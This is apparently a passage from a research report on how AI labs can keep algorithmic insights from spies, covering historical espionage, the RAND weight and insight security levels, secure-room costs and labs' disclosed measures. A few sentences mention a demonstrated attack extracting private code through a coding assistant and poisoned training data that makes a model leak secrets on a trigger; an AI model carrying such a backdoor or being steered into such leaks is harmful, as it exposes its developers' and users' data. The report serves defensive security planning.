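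The laboratory had partly chosen this risk. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, argued that the work would go faster if senior scientists could discuss all of it, and Groves let him hold a regular colloquium for them. Fuchs was cleared for that kind of access. Groves's rule would have limited what Fuchs could give away, but it would also have somewhat slowed a project in which speed mattered enormously. Labs that now hold open research meetings for hundreds of staff are making the same choice.

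Investigators took years to find the spies. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after codebreakers had read enough old Soviet cables to point to him. He had first given Gold an account of the work at Los Alamos almost five years earlier, and the Soviet Union had since tested its copy of the bomb. American investigators questioned Hall, but he was never prosecuted.

Los Alamos is good evidence that controlling the site and the conversation is not enough. But because the site made bugging nearly impossible, the case cannot show whether Soviet officers would have used microphones if the scientists had worked in rented offices in San Francisco. The secrets also stayed useful for longer, so the gap of more than three months between Fuchs's handovers did not matter for a bomb that took years to build. Recruiting an insider is still slow today, but one already in place can send a message from home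 the same evening.

### Reading what staff wrote to each other

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. He took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not make the theft public or inform the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government and because he had taken no information about customers.

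Among public cases that did not involve a microphone, the breach of OpenAI's forum is the closest parallel to a bugged meeting room at an AI lab. The hacker got written discussions in which researchers explained things to each other in their own words, which is what an eavesdropper would want. The public account relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published what the forum contained. If OpenAI was right about him, he acted alone and remotely, without needing a state's resources. An outside service would probably have needed an OC4 operation to listen to the same people in OpenAI's offices.

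Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give an invented example of how such messages get there. A researcher who chooses training data asks a colleague on Slack how a new training recipe depends on the data. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker then needs access to only one of those accounts or her laptop to get something worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computation. No one can tell how many copies exist. If the colleague had answered her aloud, a bug would have picked up the recipe only if it was in that room on that day.

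Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that the same knowledge also builds up in email attachments, drafts of conference talks, grant applications, old experiments and local copies on personal devices. Outside companies that provide chat, code storage and shared documents hold much of it too, so an attacker can target them instead of the lab.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for an unknown software flaw, depending on the product it affects. A 2017 RAND study found that such flaws stay secret for almost seven years on average after someone develops an attack for them. A buyer can therefore use one flaw against many targets, while a microphone in a lab's meeting room records only that room. Attackers often don't need an unknown flaw, because someone has left a password exposed or a database open.

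### Speech that becomes text

Spoken discussions increasingly leave written records. Video-meeting software can record a call, transcribe it, label each speaker and send everyone a summary. This is useful to staff who missed the meeting, but it would also be useful to a thief. Soundproofing the room does not protect a transcript stored on a server.

The meeting software's transcript is usually better than anything a hidden microphone could produce. When people join a call from their own computers, the software records each voice up close, which roughly halved the errors in the Whisper tests on meetings. The software also keeps the shared slides, the names of those present and often a link to the document under discussion. Without these, a listener with a bug would have to guess what a phrase like "this curve" referred to.

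An intruder who gets in today can also read last year's notes and follow an idea from the first suggestion through the failed attempts, whereas a bug picks up only what is said after it is installed. Text takes up even less space than recordings, so size is no obstacle to copying it.

As researchers delegate more work to AI agents, they put more of their research in writing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough, because it covers work that people still supervised and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. To give an agent work, a researcher has to type out the goal, what to try and often what has already failed, much of which would have been discussed in person a few years ago. The agent's results and reasoning may also go into a log.

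AI agents with wide access create another way for secrets to leak. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an AI coding assistant that can search a company's whole code base may show users methods from projects they have no permission to see. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects. Security staff at leading AI companies told the RAND team they worried that someone might tamper with training data to make a model later leak secrets when a particular trigger appeared. This attack has so far been shown mostly in the laboratory.

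Network intrusion is probably getting easier. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models were improving at its hacking tasks faster than earlier trends had suggested. An attacker who can hand skilled work to a model needs fewer experts, though AI helps less with planting a microphone inside an office. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, so the net effect on intrusion is uncertain.

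This could change if labs turned off meeting transcripts and moved sensitive discussion back into speech. Conversations would then contain more of what is worth stealing, and soundproofing would matter more. A lab that bans notes in a meeting room with thin walls may only replace the risk of stolen notes with the risk of eavesdropping.

### What RAND's experts thought

The RAND study is the only systematic attempt to ask specialists how someone would steal algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten in person and ten by questionnaire. The study centred on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Beforehand, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible each attack was for each of the five grades of attacker and how well particular defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, coded the notes by theme,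 and compared the ratings of attackers with the ratings of defences to look for gaps. They later asked for comments on a draft, including from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

| Area of expertise | Participants |
|---|---|
| Security engineering | 4 |
| Security leadership | 4 |
| Human-intelligence attacks | 3 |
| Hardware security | 3 |
| Security product management | 2 |
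| Supply-chain attacks | 1 |
| Radio-frequency and over-the-air attacks | 1 |
| AI research | 1 |
| AI safety | 1 |

The table has no entry for acoustics or bug sweeps, so the person who worked on radio attacks probably had the background closest to bugged rooms. The group also had only one AI researcher, although judging how much a rival could do with an overheard sentence largely requires AI expertise.

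The experts consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, and they rated human and process weaknesses as highly feasible for all five grades of attacker to exploit. They thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees or tampered software from outside suppliers, or trick staff into doing something unsafe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that ordinary weaknesses take priority over exotic spy techniques. Earlier RAND work on model weights supports this conclusion. It reported that 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and that more than 11% of reported American data breaches were accidental disclosures by the organisation itself.

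These findings fit the public cases, but the two aren't fully independent, since the experts had presumably read about the same spies and hackers. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human-intelligence attacks and could be expected to take them seriously. But eight were security engineers and leaders, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the agreement about insiders as overwhelming.

The scores are harder to use than the written findings. According to the methods chapter, the experts gave each attack a yes-or-no rating, and the researchers combined these ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. According to the results chapter, the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5. If the first account is right, a high score shows that many experts thought an attack possible, but not how easy they thought it was. An attack that all 20 considered barely feasible would get the top score,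 and one that ten considered trivial and ten impossible would land in the middle. With only 20 experts, one changed vote would shift a score by about 0.2 points.

Nobody outside RAND can check how much this matters for microphones, because the study doesn't publish the scores needed to compare a bug in a conference room with a bribe or a stolen password. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, which means splitting secrets so that each person knows only the part they need. The other appendices cover the study's methods, the attacks, the defences and examples of insights.

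The experts in the study put people first among the routes to secrets, but they also take eavesdropping seriously. For a thief who wants weights, listening to staff is at most one step in a longer operation. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call visual and audio surveillance high-priority attacks, because a short conversation may contain the whole secret. They added six attacks to the earlier list of threats to weights: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, elicitation, former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data.

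Some of those with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that sound insulation, shielded facilities and similar measures were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

One explanation is that each side knows the attacks it has dealt with. A network defender sees intrusions every week and may never have come across a hidden listening device. A former intelligence officer may know of operations that governments have never made public, so his opinion may rest on evidence that outsiders lack. He may also regard secure rooms as normal because he has spent his career in them. An outsider cannot tell how much of his opinion comes from evidence and how much from habit, and the study does not report how many people were on each side.

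The two camps may also have been answering different questions. A wall can be essential for stopping a top-priority operation by a leading state and still be poor value for a lab that has more pressing weaknesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noticed something similar in the wider argument about costly security. Both sides generally accepted that strong measures were needed and that they were costly, but differed over whether protecting the insights was worth the disruption.

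The experts met before AI agents did a noticeable share of research at the labs. If the workshop took place now, they might well worry more about logs and automated intrusion. There is less reason to think they would worry more about microphones, except that a model can now read transcripts cheaply.

### How often each route appears in public cases

A survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000. About 46% involved cyber espionage, and many of the others involved a person who took, bought or passed on information. A little over half targeted commercial technology, and 29% targeted military technology.

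These shares fairly describe the cases that became public, but they are a poor guide to what an AI lab should expect. The survey covers only one country's spying on one other country. It leaves out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property, a category that would include many disputes about departing employees. It also counts each reported instance once, whether the thief got one document or the records of millions of people.

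The survey's most serious limit for this comparison is that it can't include bugs nobody found. Network intruders often leave traces in logs that investigators can read months later. Insiders change jobs, boast, fall out with their handlers or, like Fuchs, confess. A recorder removed at the end of the week leaves nothing behind, and few companies search for one while it is there. Suppose investigators discover one insider theft in five but only one bug in a hundred (these rates are invented for illustration). Fifty known insider thefts and one known bug would then represent 250 thefts and 100 bugs, a real ratio of 2.5 to one rather than fifty to one.

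The true number of listening devices is probably still lower, because an intelligence service that can read a company's messages from abroad has little reason to send officers into its offices. That argument is weaker for conversations that never reach the network.

### The three routes side by side

The routes can also work together. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, and if the charge against him is true, he was an insider who needed a microphone to hear some of his own company's meetings. An intruder can use a stolen calendar to find out which room to bug, and a recruited employee can identify which stolen documents matter.

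The table covers each route separately, for a lab in its own offices in a country whose government is not the adversary. The entries are rough judgements based on the cases above and the earlier microphone cases.

| | Insider or other human source | Network intrusion | Microphone in or near the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A willing, pressured or careless person who knows the secret | A working account, a software flaw or a supplier's system, from anywhere | Entry to the room or a listening post close to it, often more than once |
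| Cost | From nothing for a volunteer to years of work for a placed candidate | Almost nothing for an exposed password, up to millions for a rare flaw | A cheap device, but costly entry and upkeep for an outsider |
| Coverage | What one person can open, attend and remember | Everything written in the systems the intruder reaches, including old material | One room, from the day the device starts |
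| Chance of detection | Moderate, often only after the person has left | Moderate, since logs may remain | Low while it sits there, higher at each visit and during a search |
| What it yields that the others do not | Answers to questions, and judgement about what matters | Exact code and settings, with a searchable history | Unguarded talk that nobody wrote down, without needing anyone in the meeting to cooperate |

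## What security roadmaps propose and what labs do

Four plans published since 2024 describe how AI labs could defend themselves against foreign states. All four mention SCIFs, the US government's accredited secure rooms, but they differ on what should go inside them. One proposes that every researcher work in a SCIF, while another proposes that level of protection only for the machines that hold the model weights.

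### Every researcher in a SCIF

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the broadest proposal in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that labs were neglecting their algorithmic secrets, which needed protection sooner than weights because researchers were already working out the ideas for the models he worried about, which did not exist yet. As signs of weak security, he mentioned staff chatter at San Francisco parties and office windows that anyone can look through.

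He then listed measures he thought would keep out a determined state. They included having all research personnel work from a SCIF, cutting data centres off from outside networks, vetting staff much more strictly, monitoring them constantly and rigidly dividing information between teams.

Under this proposal, a researcher reading code alone would work in a SCIF, and so would a team discussing a failed training run. Nobody would have to decide which conversations are sensitive enough to need the room, a hard decision under the other plans. But everyone would have to follow a SCIF's rules on phones and laptops all day.

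Aschenbrenner gave the idea one line and did not discuss how to build the rooms. He expected the US government to take over the most advanced AI work within a few years and move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure site. His line therefore makes more sense as part of a plan for a government site like Los Alamos than as advice to a private company. Such a site would also depend on vetting as heavily as Los Alamos did, because a SCIF does not stop cleared insiders like Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, from leaking what they know.

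### RAND's levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of defence, SL1 to SL5, one for each grade of attacker. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies.

The RAND team deliberately left out know-how. They pointed out that a model's architecture contains much less information than its weights, so a thief can take it out through a network or "in the mind of an engineer". Many more people also need to know it to do their jobs. The team was judging which secret a lab could realistically guard, so its choice is weak evidence of which one matters more.

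The choice shaped the defences, many of which limit how much data can leave a system. A lab could follow these limits and still lose all its ideas, because ideas take up far less data than weights. At SL3, for example, a lab can let approved researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as the server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take almost 300 years to get out, while the text of a half-hour research talk, about 27 kilobytes, would take four minutes. Even at SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, enough for almost 7,000 hours of compressed speech.

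Some of the other measures concern eavesdropping. At SL3, RAND wants staff to search the premises thoroughly for unauthorized devices, for example monthly. This measure is listed alongside the rules for guarding data centres, so it is unclear whether a lab would also have to search its meeting rooms.

At SL4 the equipment that holds the weights must be out of sight of windows, away from thin walls shared with untrusted neighbours, and in a room without untrusted devices. Technicians also remove its cameras, speakers and audio boards. These precautions guard against stray signals and visual observation, and the RAND team stated that SL4 does not require anything like a SCIF. The level's clearest rule about speech is that staff should not discuss the system protecting the weights outside places the lab considers secure. That rule does not cover other research topics, such as a new training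 method.

SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets, and RAND refers readers to the ICD 705 specifications for some of the details. A lab would not need government accreditation, but it should consult the government for the full requirements. Staff would inspect every device on the isolated network about once a week for bugs, drill holes and swapped cables.

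The RAND team thought no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Their experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Two general principles from this work also apply to meeting rooms. First, spending more on defence against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another, so a soundproof room does not compensate for an open chat archive. Second, a lab should have several independent layers of defence, each of which would hold if all the others failed. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

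Conversations are hard to protect with layers of defence, because a thick wall, a phone ban and a bug sweep mostly stop different attacks. A neighbour with a contact microphone has to get past only the wall, and an employee with a recorder in his pocket has to get past only the phone ban.

### RAND's levels for insights

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed the security of insights, which the first study had left out. Their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five grades of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, plus the measures for weights at the same number. A lab can still aim for different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 and ISL2, if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

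The table shows the measures at each level that bear most directly on listening and looking.

| Level | For weights (2024) | Added for insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None aimed at eavesdropping | None aimed at speech |
| 2 | Cameras, alarms and guards at offices | Managers limit technical discussions to people who need them |
| 3 | Routine searches for unauthorized devices | Views through windows blocked, whiteboards not left unattended, formal compartments with code names |
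| 4 | Weights kept away from windows and thin shared walls, with no phones nearby | Masking on windows, isolated rooms for extremely sensitive discussions, zones without outside devices, searches at exits |
| 5 | Protection equivalent to that for the government's most closely held secrets | ICD 705 standard for facilities with the highest-value insights, no talk outside approved areas |

ISL1 adds a few computer defences, such as software that detects intruders on laptops. ISL2 is the first level to cover speech. Managers and team leaders restrict research results, design documents and technical discussions to people with a clear need for them, and anyone who wants to share them more widely has to justify it. This requires no construction, but it would be a significant change at a lab where hundreds of people attend the same research talks.

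At **ISL3**, the protection is against people looking in. A lab checks whether anyone outside, or in a neighbouring space it doesn't control, can see its screens, whiteboards or printouts. If so, it can add film, blinds or partitions, or remove the window. Its clean-desk rule also covers whiteboards in conference rooms.

Under ISL3, the informal sharing rules also become formal compartments. Each compartment has an official list of members and a code name unrelated to its contents. Staff keep the list of code names and their meanings secret too. Code names are one of the few inexpensive measures that protect speech anywhere, since a stranger who overhears two researchers at lunch may learn only that something called "Heron" is going badly. They help less against someone who records a whole meeting, because the discussion would soon reveal the subject.

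Oddly, none of the measures that ISL3 adds are aimed at sound. A dishonest employee who leaves a recorder in a meeting room is exactly the kind of attacker this level is meant to stop, along with industrial spies. Its rule against personal devices is mainly meant to keep them off the lab's networks, so a phone could still lie on the table during a meeting.

The device searches carried over from SL3 would help only if the lab takes "premises" to include its offices. Otherwise, a lab could meet ISL3 without searching a meeting room. That looks like an oversight, perhaps because the search requirement came from a study of data centres.

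**ISL4** is the first level that includes acoustic protection. Outside windows at facilities with sensitive insights have acoustic or electromagnetic masking to hinder listeners, and staff discuss "extremely sensitive insights" only in dedicated, noise-proofed rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not define "extremely sensitive" or give a sound rating for the rooms, so a lab with rooms built to STC 50 and a lab with a foam-lined phone booth could both claim ISL4.

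The rule also leaves a large middle category. Discussions that are sensitive, but not extremely so, can go on in ordinary rooms.

Several other ISL4 measures matter as much for meetings as the walls do. Staff and visitors leave phones, watches and personal laptops outside certain zones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest metal shielding for some secure meeting rooms. This goes further than the US government's 2021 rules for domestic secure rooms, under which shielding depended on a specialist's advice. Sensors check for hidden radio transmitters, and the security team scans the lab's networks for unregistered cameras and smart speakers. Neither would detect a recorder that doesn't transmit, but the lab enforces its ban on outside devices partly by physical screening. It also screens people leaving the secure area, which can include searching bags and clothing. Either check could catch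 an employee who carries a recorder in each morning and out each evening.

ISL4 also includes what spies call a canary trap. The lab gives different groups slightly different versions of a training recipe or setting and watches for any version to turn up outside. Most of the examples Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give are written, but a team leader could do the same aloud. The lab can then tell which group leaked, but only after the leak and only if it sees what the thief received.

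ISL4, which is below the top level, allows remote work only from approved, fixed office locations. This rules out working from a kitchen with an open window.

At ISL5, staff may discuss insights only inside approved secure areas, and this rule expressly covers personal conversations. The facilities with the highest-value insights must meet the physical and technical standard that accompanies ICD 705. Staff may not work on insights remotely, and their travel is restricted. Some insights are open only to people with a government security clearance or an equivalent check, and staff might have to live on site.

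The speech ban is probably the most demanding of these rules and the hardest to enforce. A lab can check door logs to see who entered a room, but it has no record of what two colleagues said on the walk home. On-site housing would give the lab more oversight of people's free time, which few researchers would accept from a private employer.

For a lab in the United States, ISL5 comes close to a domestic secure room with added shielding. Neither set of levels mentions the stricter rules for rooms abroad. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want different compartments to have separate suppliers, so that one compromised vendor cannot reach them all, but they do not ask a lab to watch every uncleared builder or escort building materials from the factory.

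The reference to ICD 705 fits poorly with ISL5's purpose, because the government's sound rules address accidental overhearing while ISL5 is meant to resist the world's most capable spies. ISL5 also keeps the masking and isolated rooms from ISL4, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

### What the levels do not decide

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection would involve and what a lab would probably need to protect a given insight against a given attacker. They take no position on which insights deserve protection, though they think some do and others might do more good if published. So it would be wrong to cite the study as a recommendation that AI labs build soundproof rooms.

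They also do not rank the measures within a level, so a lab moving to ISL4 gets no advice on whether to pay first for acoustic rooms or for guards at the exit. They do not match measures to types of insight either, because the same training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its developers' heads, each open to different attacks. This is a fair reason for a general framework to stay general, but a lab deciding about rooms most needs the comparison it leaves out.

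They come closest to giving advice on timing. They expect that most labs can reach ISL2 quickly, and compare ISL3 with what security-conscious defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a lab works. Because buildings take a long time to alter, they suggest that a lab that may need ISL4 start early on shielding and on changes for visual and acoustic privacy. Facilities for ISL5 could take years, partly because of accreditation and coordination with the government. The earlier RAND team thought accreditation was unnecessary for protecting weights.

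### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to turn the top level into a standard that a lab could build to. They published version 0.1 in March and updated it in June, writing for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The task force's goal is for leading AI infrastructure to be able to withstand nation-state attacks by 2028 or 2029.

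The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as letting American labs activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. The task force does not expect labs to operate at SL5 now, but a secure facility takes longer than six months to design and build, so a lab would have to build one before knowing whether it needed it. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on work with long lead times, such as construction and hardware purchases.

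For physical security, the standard draws on ICD 705 because the US government's general catalogue of security controls has no direct equivalent for building a facility. It uses only part of ICD 705. How much it uses depends on whether the lab is concerned only about theft of weights and the cryptographic keys that protect them, or also about sabotage, AI systems acting outside their developers' control, and theft of algorithmic know-how.

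This choice probably decides whether acoustics matter at all. A data hall needs strong walls, controlled entry and protection against stray signals, but researchers don't plan their work there. If know-how is also in scope, the secure facility has to include the places where people talk. The standard lists AI research that could help an adversary build comparable systems among the assets it protects. Even so, a lab could adopt the narrower version and truthfully say it was following the parts of ICD 705 that apply to it, while its researchers met in glass-walled rooms.

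Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705, with additional rules for AI data centres and "AI SCIFs". The existing rules suit people who read documents and hold meetings in a closed room. AI researchers need a fast connection to thousands of chips and increasingly work with AI agents that read their notes and sometimes attend their calls. Applying the existing rules unchanged would either stop much of that work or require so many exceptions that the rules would protect little. So far the adapted rules are only a suggestion, and a lab building an AI SCIF today would have to work out the exceptions itself.

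Some proposals for secure rooms at labs aim to protect the lab from visitors rather than from eavesdroppers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that outside auditors need to examine a model's inner workings, and discusses physical safeguards that would let them do so without leaking secrets. A room for this purpose needs locked-down computers and a rule about phones and bags, but its walls could be ordinary, so building one would not necessarily give a lab a private place to talk.

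### What labs have disclosed

There is little public information about labs' own measures, and most of it comes from 2025. In March of that year, CNBC reported that Anthropic had begun sweeping its offices for bugs, a practice known as technical surveillance countermeasures. Routine searches for hidden devices are an SL3 measure on RAND's scale for protecting model weights, and Anthropic was applying them to the places where its staff talk, which supports the broader reading of "premises".

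OpenAI staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before discussing it in shared office space, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025. This goes a little beyond the informal sharing rules of ISL2 and resembles the formal compartments of ISL3. The rule made sense for o1 because the most valuable thing an eavesdropper could learn was that the method worked. But it relies on people noticing who is within earshot, and it does not protect against a recorder like the one that prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid in a conference room.

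The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that job candidates at Safe Superintelligence, a lab Ilya Sutskever co-founded after he left OpenAI, had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks radio signals, before entering its offices. On RAND's scale for insights, zones without outside devices first appear at ISL4. A small company with few visitors can adopt such a rule easily, but a large lab with customers and caterers coming through every day would find it harder. The reported rule covers candidates, who are in the building for an afternoon, but employees are there all year.

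Some labs also work for government customers who handle classified material. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for American national security agencies, for use only in classified environments. Anyone discussing classified details of such work must use an accredited room, whether it belongs to the lab, a contractor or an agency. The accreditation protects the government's information. No leading lab appears to have said publicly that it holds its own research meetings in a SCIF.

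The measures that labs have disclosed are mostly cheap and concern people and devices. Labs may have done more, since they have good reason not to reveal which rooms are soundproof. The public record is therefore weak evidence of how their offices are protected, but it shows that at least one lab took hidden microphones seriously well before the arrest at OpenAI.

### What safety frameworks and laws cover

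Leading labs publish safety frameworks that commit them to adding protections as their models become more dangerous. The security parts have focused on protecting model weights. When Anthropic activated its third safety level in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Google DeepMind has used RAND's security levels for weights to recommend how much security a model should have at each capability threshold.

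The frameworks' purpose and design help explain this, along with the difficulty of guarding ideas. They deal mainly with the danger that someone will misuse a capable model, and stolen weights make that possible much sooner than a stolen method does. The commitments also apply when a particular model crosses a threshold, but a method isn't tied to a single model, and researchers may discuss it a year before there is a model to test.

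Public rules also focus on model weights. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft and unauthorized access, and its detailed security measures concentrate on unreleased weights. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, but not how they protect algorithmic secrets. A lab could comply with both without restricting where its researchers discuss their ideas.

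The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an American company sue over stolen know-how, such as methods and designs, but only if the company took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lab that lets anyone sit in on its research meetings could therefore weaken its case.

"Reasonable" protection is far less than embassy-grade protection, however. In a 1970 case about photographers who flew over an unfinished DuPont chemical plant to learn about a secret process, an American appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put a temporary roof over the site to keep its trade secret rights. By the same reasoning, a lab could probably sue over a bugged meeting room without having built a SCIF, but winning would do little good if the listener worked for a foreign intelligence service.

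## When the protection is worth its cost

Building secure rooms is a one-time expense, but working in them slows research every year afterwards. The benefit depends largely on how well the lab has blocked other ways of getting the same secrets.

### What a secure room costs to build

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a set of spreadsheets for planning military budgets, gives the most detailed public prices. A planner starts with the price of ordinary office space and adds cost factors for size, threat, shielding, location and labour. The example for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside the United States starts from $252 per square foot. The factors add $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security staff, whose work includes watching the builders. These additions total $3.2 million in 2012 dollars.

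Sound insulation seems to be a small part of this cost. The spreadsheet adds a construction factor of 0.30, or about $76 per square foot, for rooms that need acoustic protection but no shielding. With shielding, the factor is 1.00, or $252 per square foot.

The same factors give a rough price for embassy-grade protection. They add up to 5.3 for a SCIF of this size in an unfriendly country, with shielding, the highest threat rating and security staff flown in, compared with 1.7 in the domestic example. That makes the extra cost per square foot about three times as high, before any difference in local building prices. A lab in the United States that adopted only the shielding and the closer watch on builders would reach 2.9, about 70% more than the domestic example.

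Recent commercial prices are less detailed. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), by the consulting firm Plante Moran, gives around $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. These prices are hard to compare with the Army's because they probably cover fitting out space in an existing building. Small rooms cost more per square foot because some costs hardly change with size. According to Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price*, a builder's guide, a 300-square-foot SCIF needs the same alarm system, access control and sound-rated door as one twice as big.

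An AI lab discussing its own methods doesn't need an accredited room. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) requires a SCIF only for Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence, and not for other Top Secret material. The document also has separate wall designs for STC 45 and STC 50, which is useful to a lab that needs the higher rating for video meetings.

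### How long it takes

Bryan Construction advertises that it can finish permissions, design and construction in as little as four to six months, compared with a process that takes 18 to 24 months. The faster figure is a sales claim and presumably describes a project where nothing goes wrong. According to Plante Moran, everyone who helps build a SCIF must be a US citizen, which leaves fewer contractors to choose from.

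A lab that doesn't need accreditation could probably finish a few isolated rooms in a building it already controls in about six months. A whole floor might take one to two years. Moving all research would take longer, since the lab would first have to find a building. These are rough estimates, but they fit the warning by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that facilities for the highest insight security level can take years.

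### What the restrictions do to research

People who work in a secure area all day can't have their phones with them, so they can't take a call from a child's school at their desks. They stop talking about work when they leave the room. A colleague at home can't join the discussion, and someone with a new idea on a Sunday has to go in or wait until Monday to discuss it.

Secure areas are also harder for some staff to use. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2024) reported that agencies had begun removing physical barriers for employees with disabilities, for example by adding automatic door openers to SCIFs, but barriers remained.

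Compartments have a different drawback. At the highest insight security level, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. They also expect a lab at that level to allow no exceptions, even when a system is down.

A lab that required government clearances would lose some of its people, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens and AI labs recruit from all over the world. Clearances are also slow to arrange. GAO (2026) told Congress in February 2026 that the Defense Department had still not finished a computer system for background investigations that it had expected to complete in 2019. A lab could run its own checks instead, but then it would have to decide which risks to accept.

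General Groves faced the same decision when he chose J. Robert Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos. In June 1943 an army investigator concluded that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Groves ordered his clearance the next month anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Officials also cleared Klaus Fuchs, who was spying. An AI lab that vetted its staff would probably also suspect some loyal people and clear some spies.

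The best measurement of secrecy's effect on invention comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 patent applications kept secret, roughly one in 25 filed. Inventors under an order could not disclose the invention or get a patent until officials lifted the order. Most of the orders ended on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had typically been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months.

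*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this difference. Gross compared secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and counted how often later patents cited them as related work. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work but not permanently prevented it.

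Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government contract. The secrecy did work, because new technical words from the secret patents spread into other patents and books only after the orders ended.

An acoustically protected meeting room is a much milder restriction than a secrecy order, because colleagues in the room can still build on the idea. Labs already keep many methods unpublished, so better walls add little secrecy toward outsiders. Gross's results apply more to compartmentalized research, since a team can't build on work it doesn't know about. Even there, sharing with selected people may avoid much of the damage. Gross found no detectable effect on citations for wartime contractors, who could get permission to show secret inventions to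 people such as military suppliers.

Los Alamos worked out a compromise of this kind. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, by June 1943 Oppenheimer was sharing written material with anyone whose work it would improve and leaving conversation unregulated, though he urged people to think before speaking. When Groves complained that the weekly colloquium covered too much of the project, Oppenheimer answered that it raised morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of the other sites' production schedules, which Los Alamos badly needed to know.

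Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, defended Groves's outlook, arguing that Groves understood the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. A worker at a uranium plant could do his job without knowing what the plant was for. A physicist trying to make the bomb's design work needed to know more, and AI researchers are probably closer to the physicist. The bomb was finished in under three years and the Soviet Union got the design, so both Groves and his critics could claim that events had proved them right. Nobody can know how long the bomb would have taken with stricter compartments.

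The open discussion at Los Alamos took place behind two fences. A room that outsiders can't overhear similarly lets people inside speak freely, on a smaller scale. Such a room may therefore reduce the pressure to split teams, at least where the lab trusts everyone in it.

### Three options for one lab

A hypothetical lab with 600 researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, could choose among three levels of protection. The first is four isolated rooms of 300 square feet each, with phone lockers and a monthly bug sweep, for the 60 people who work on the most sensitive projects. The second is a 20,000-square-foot floor built to the domestic standard for 120 researchers. The third is to move all 600 researchers into a facility built to that standard.

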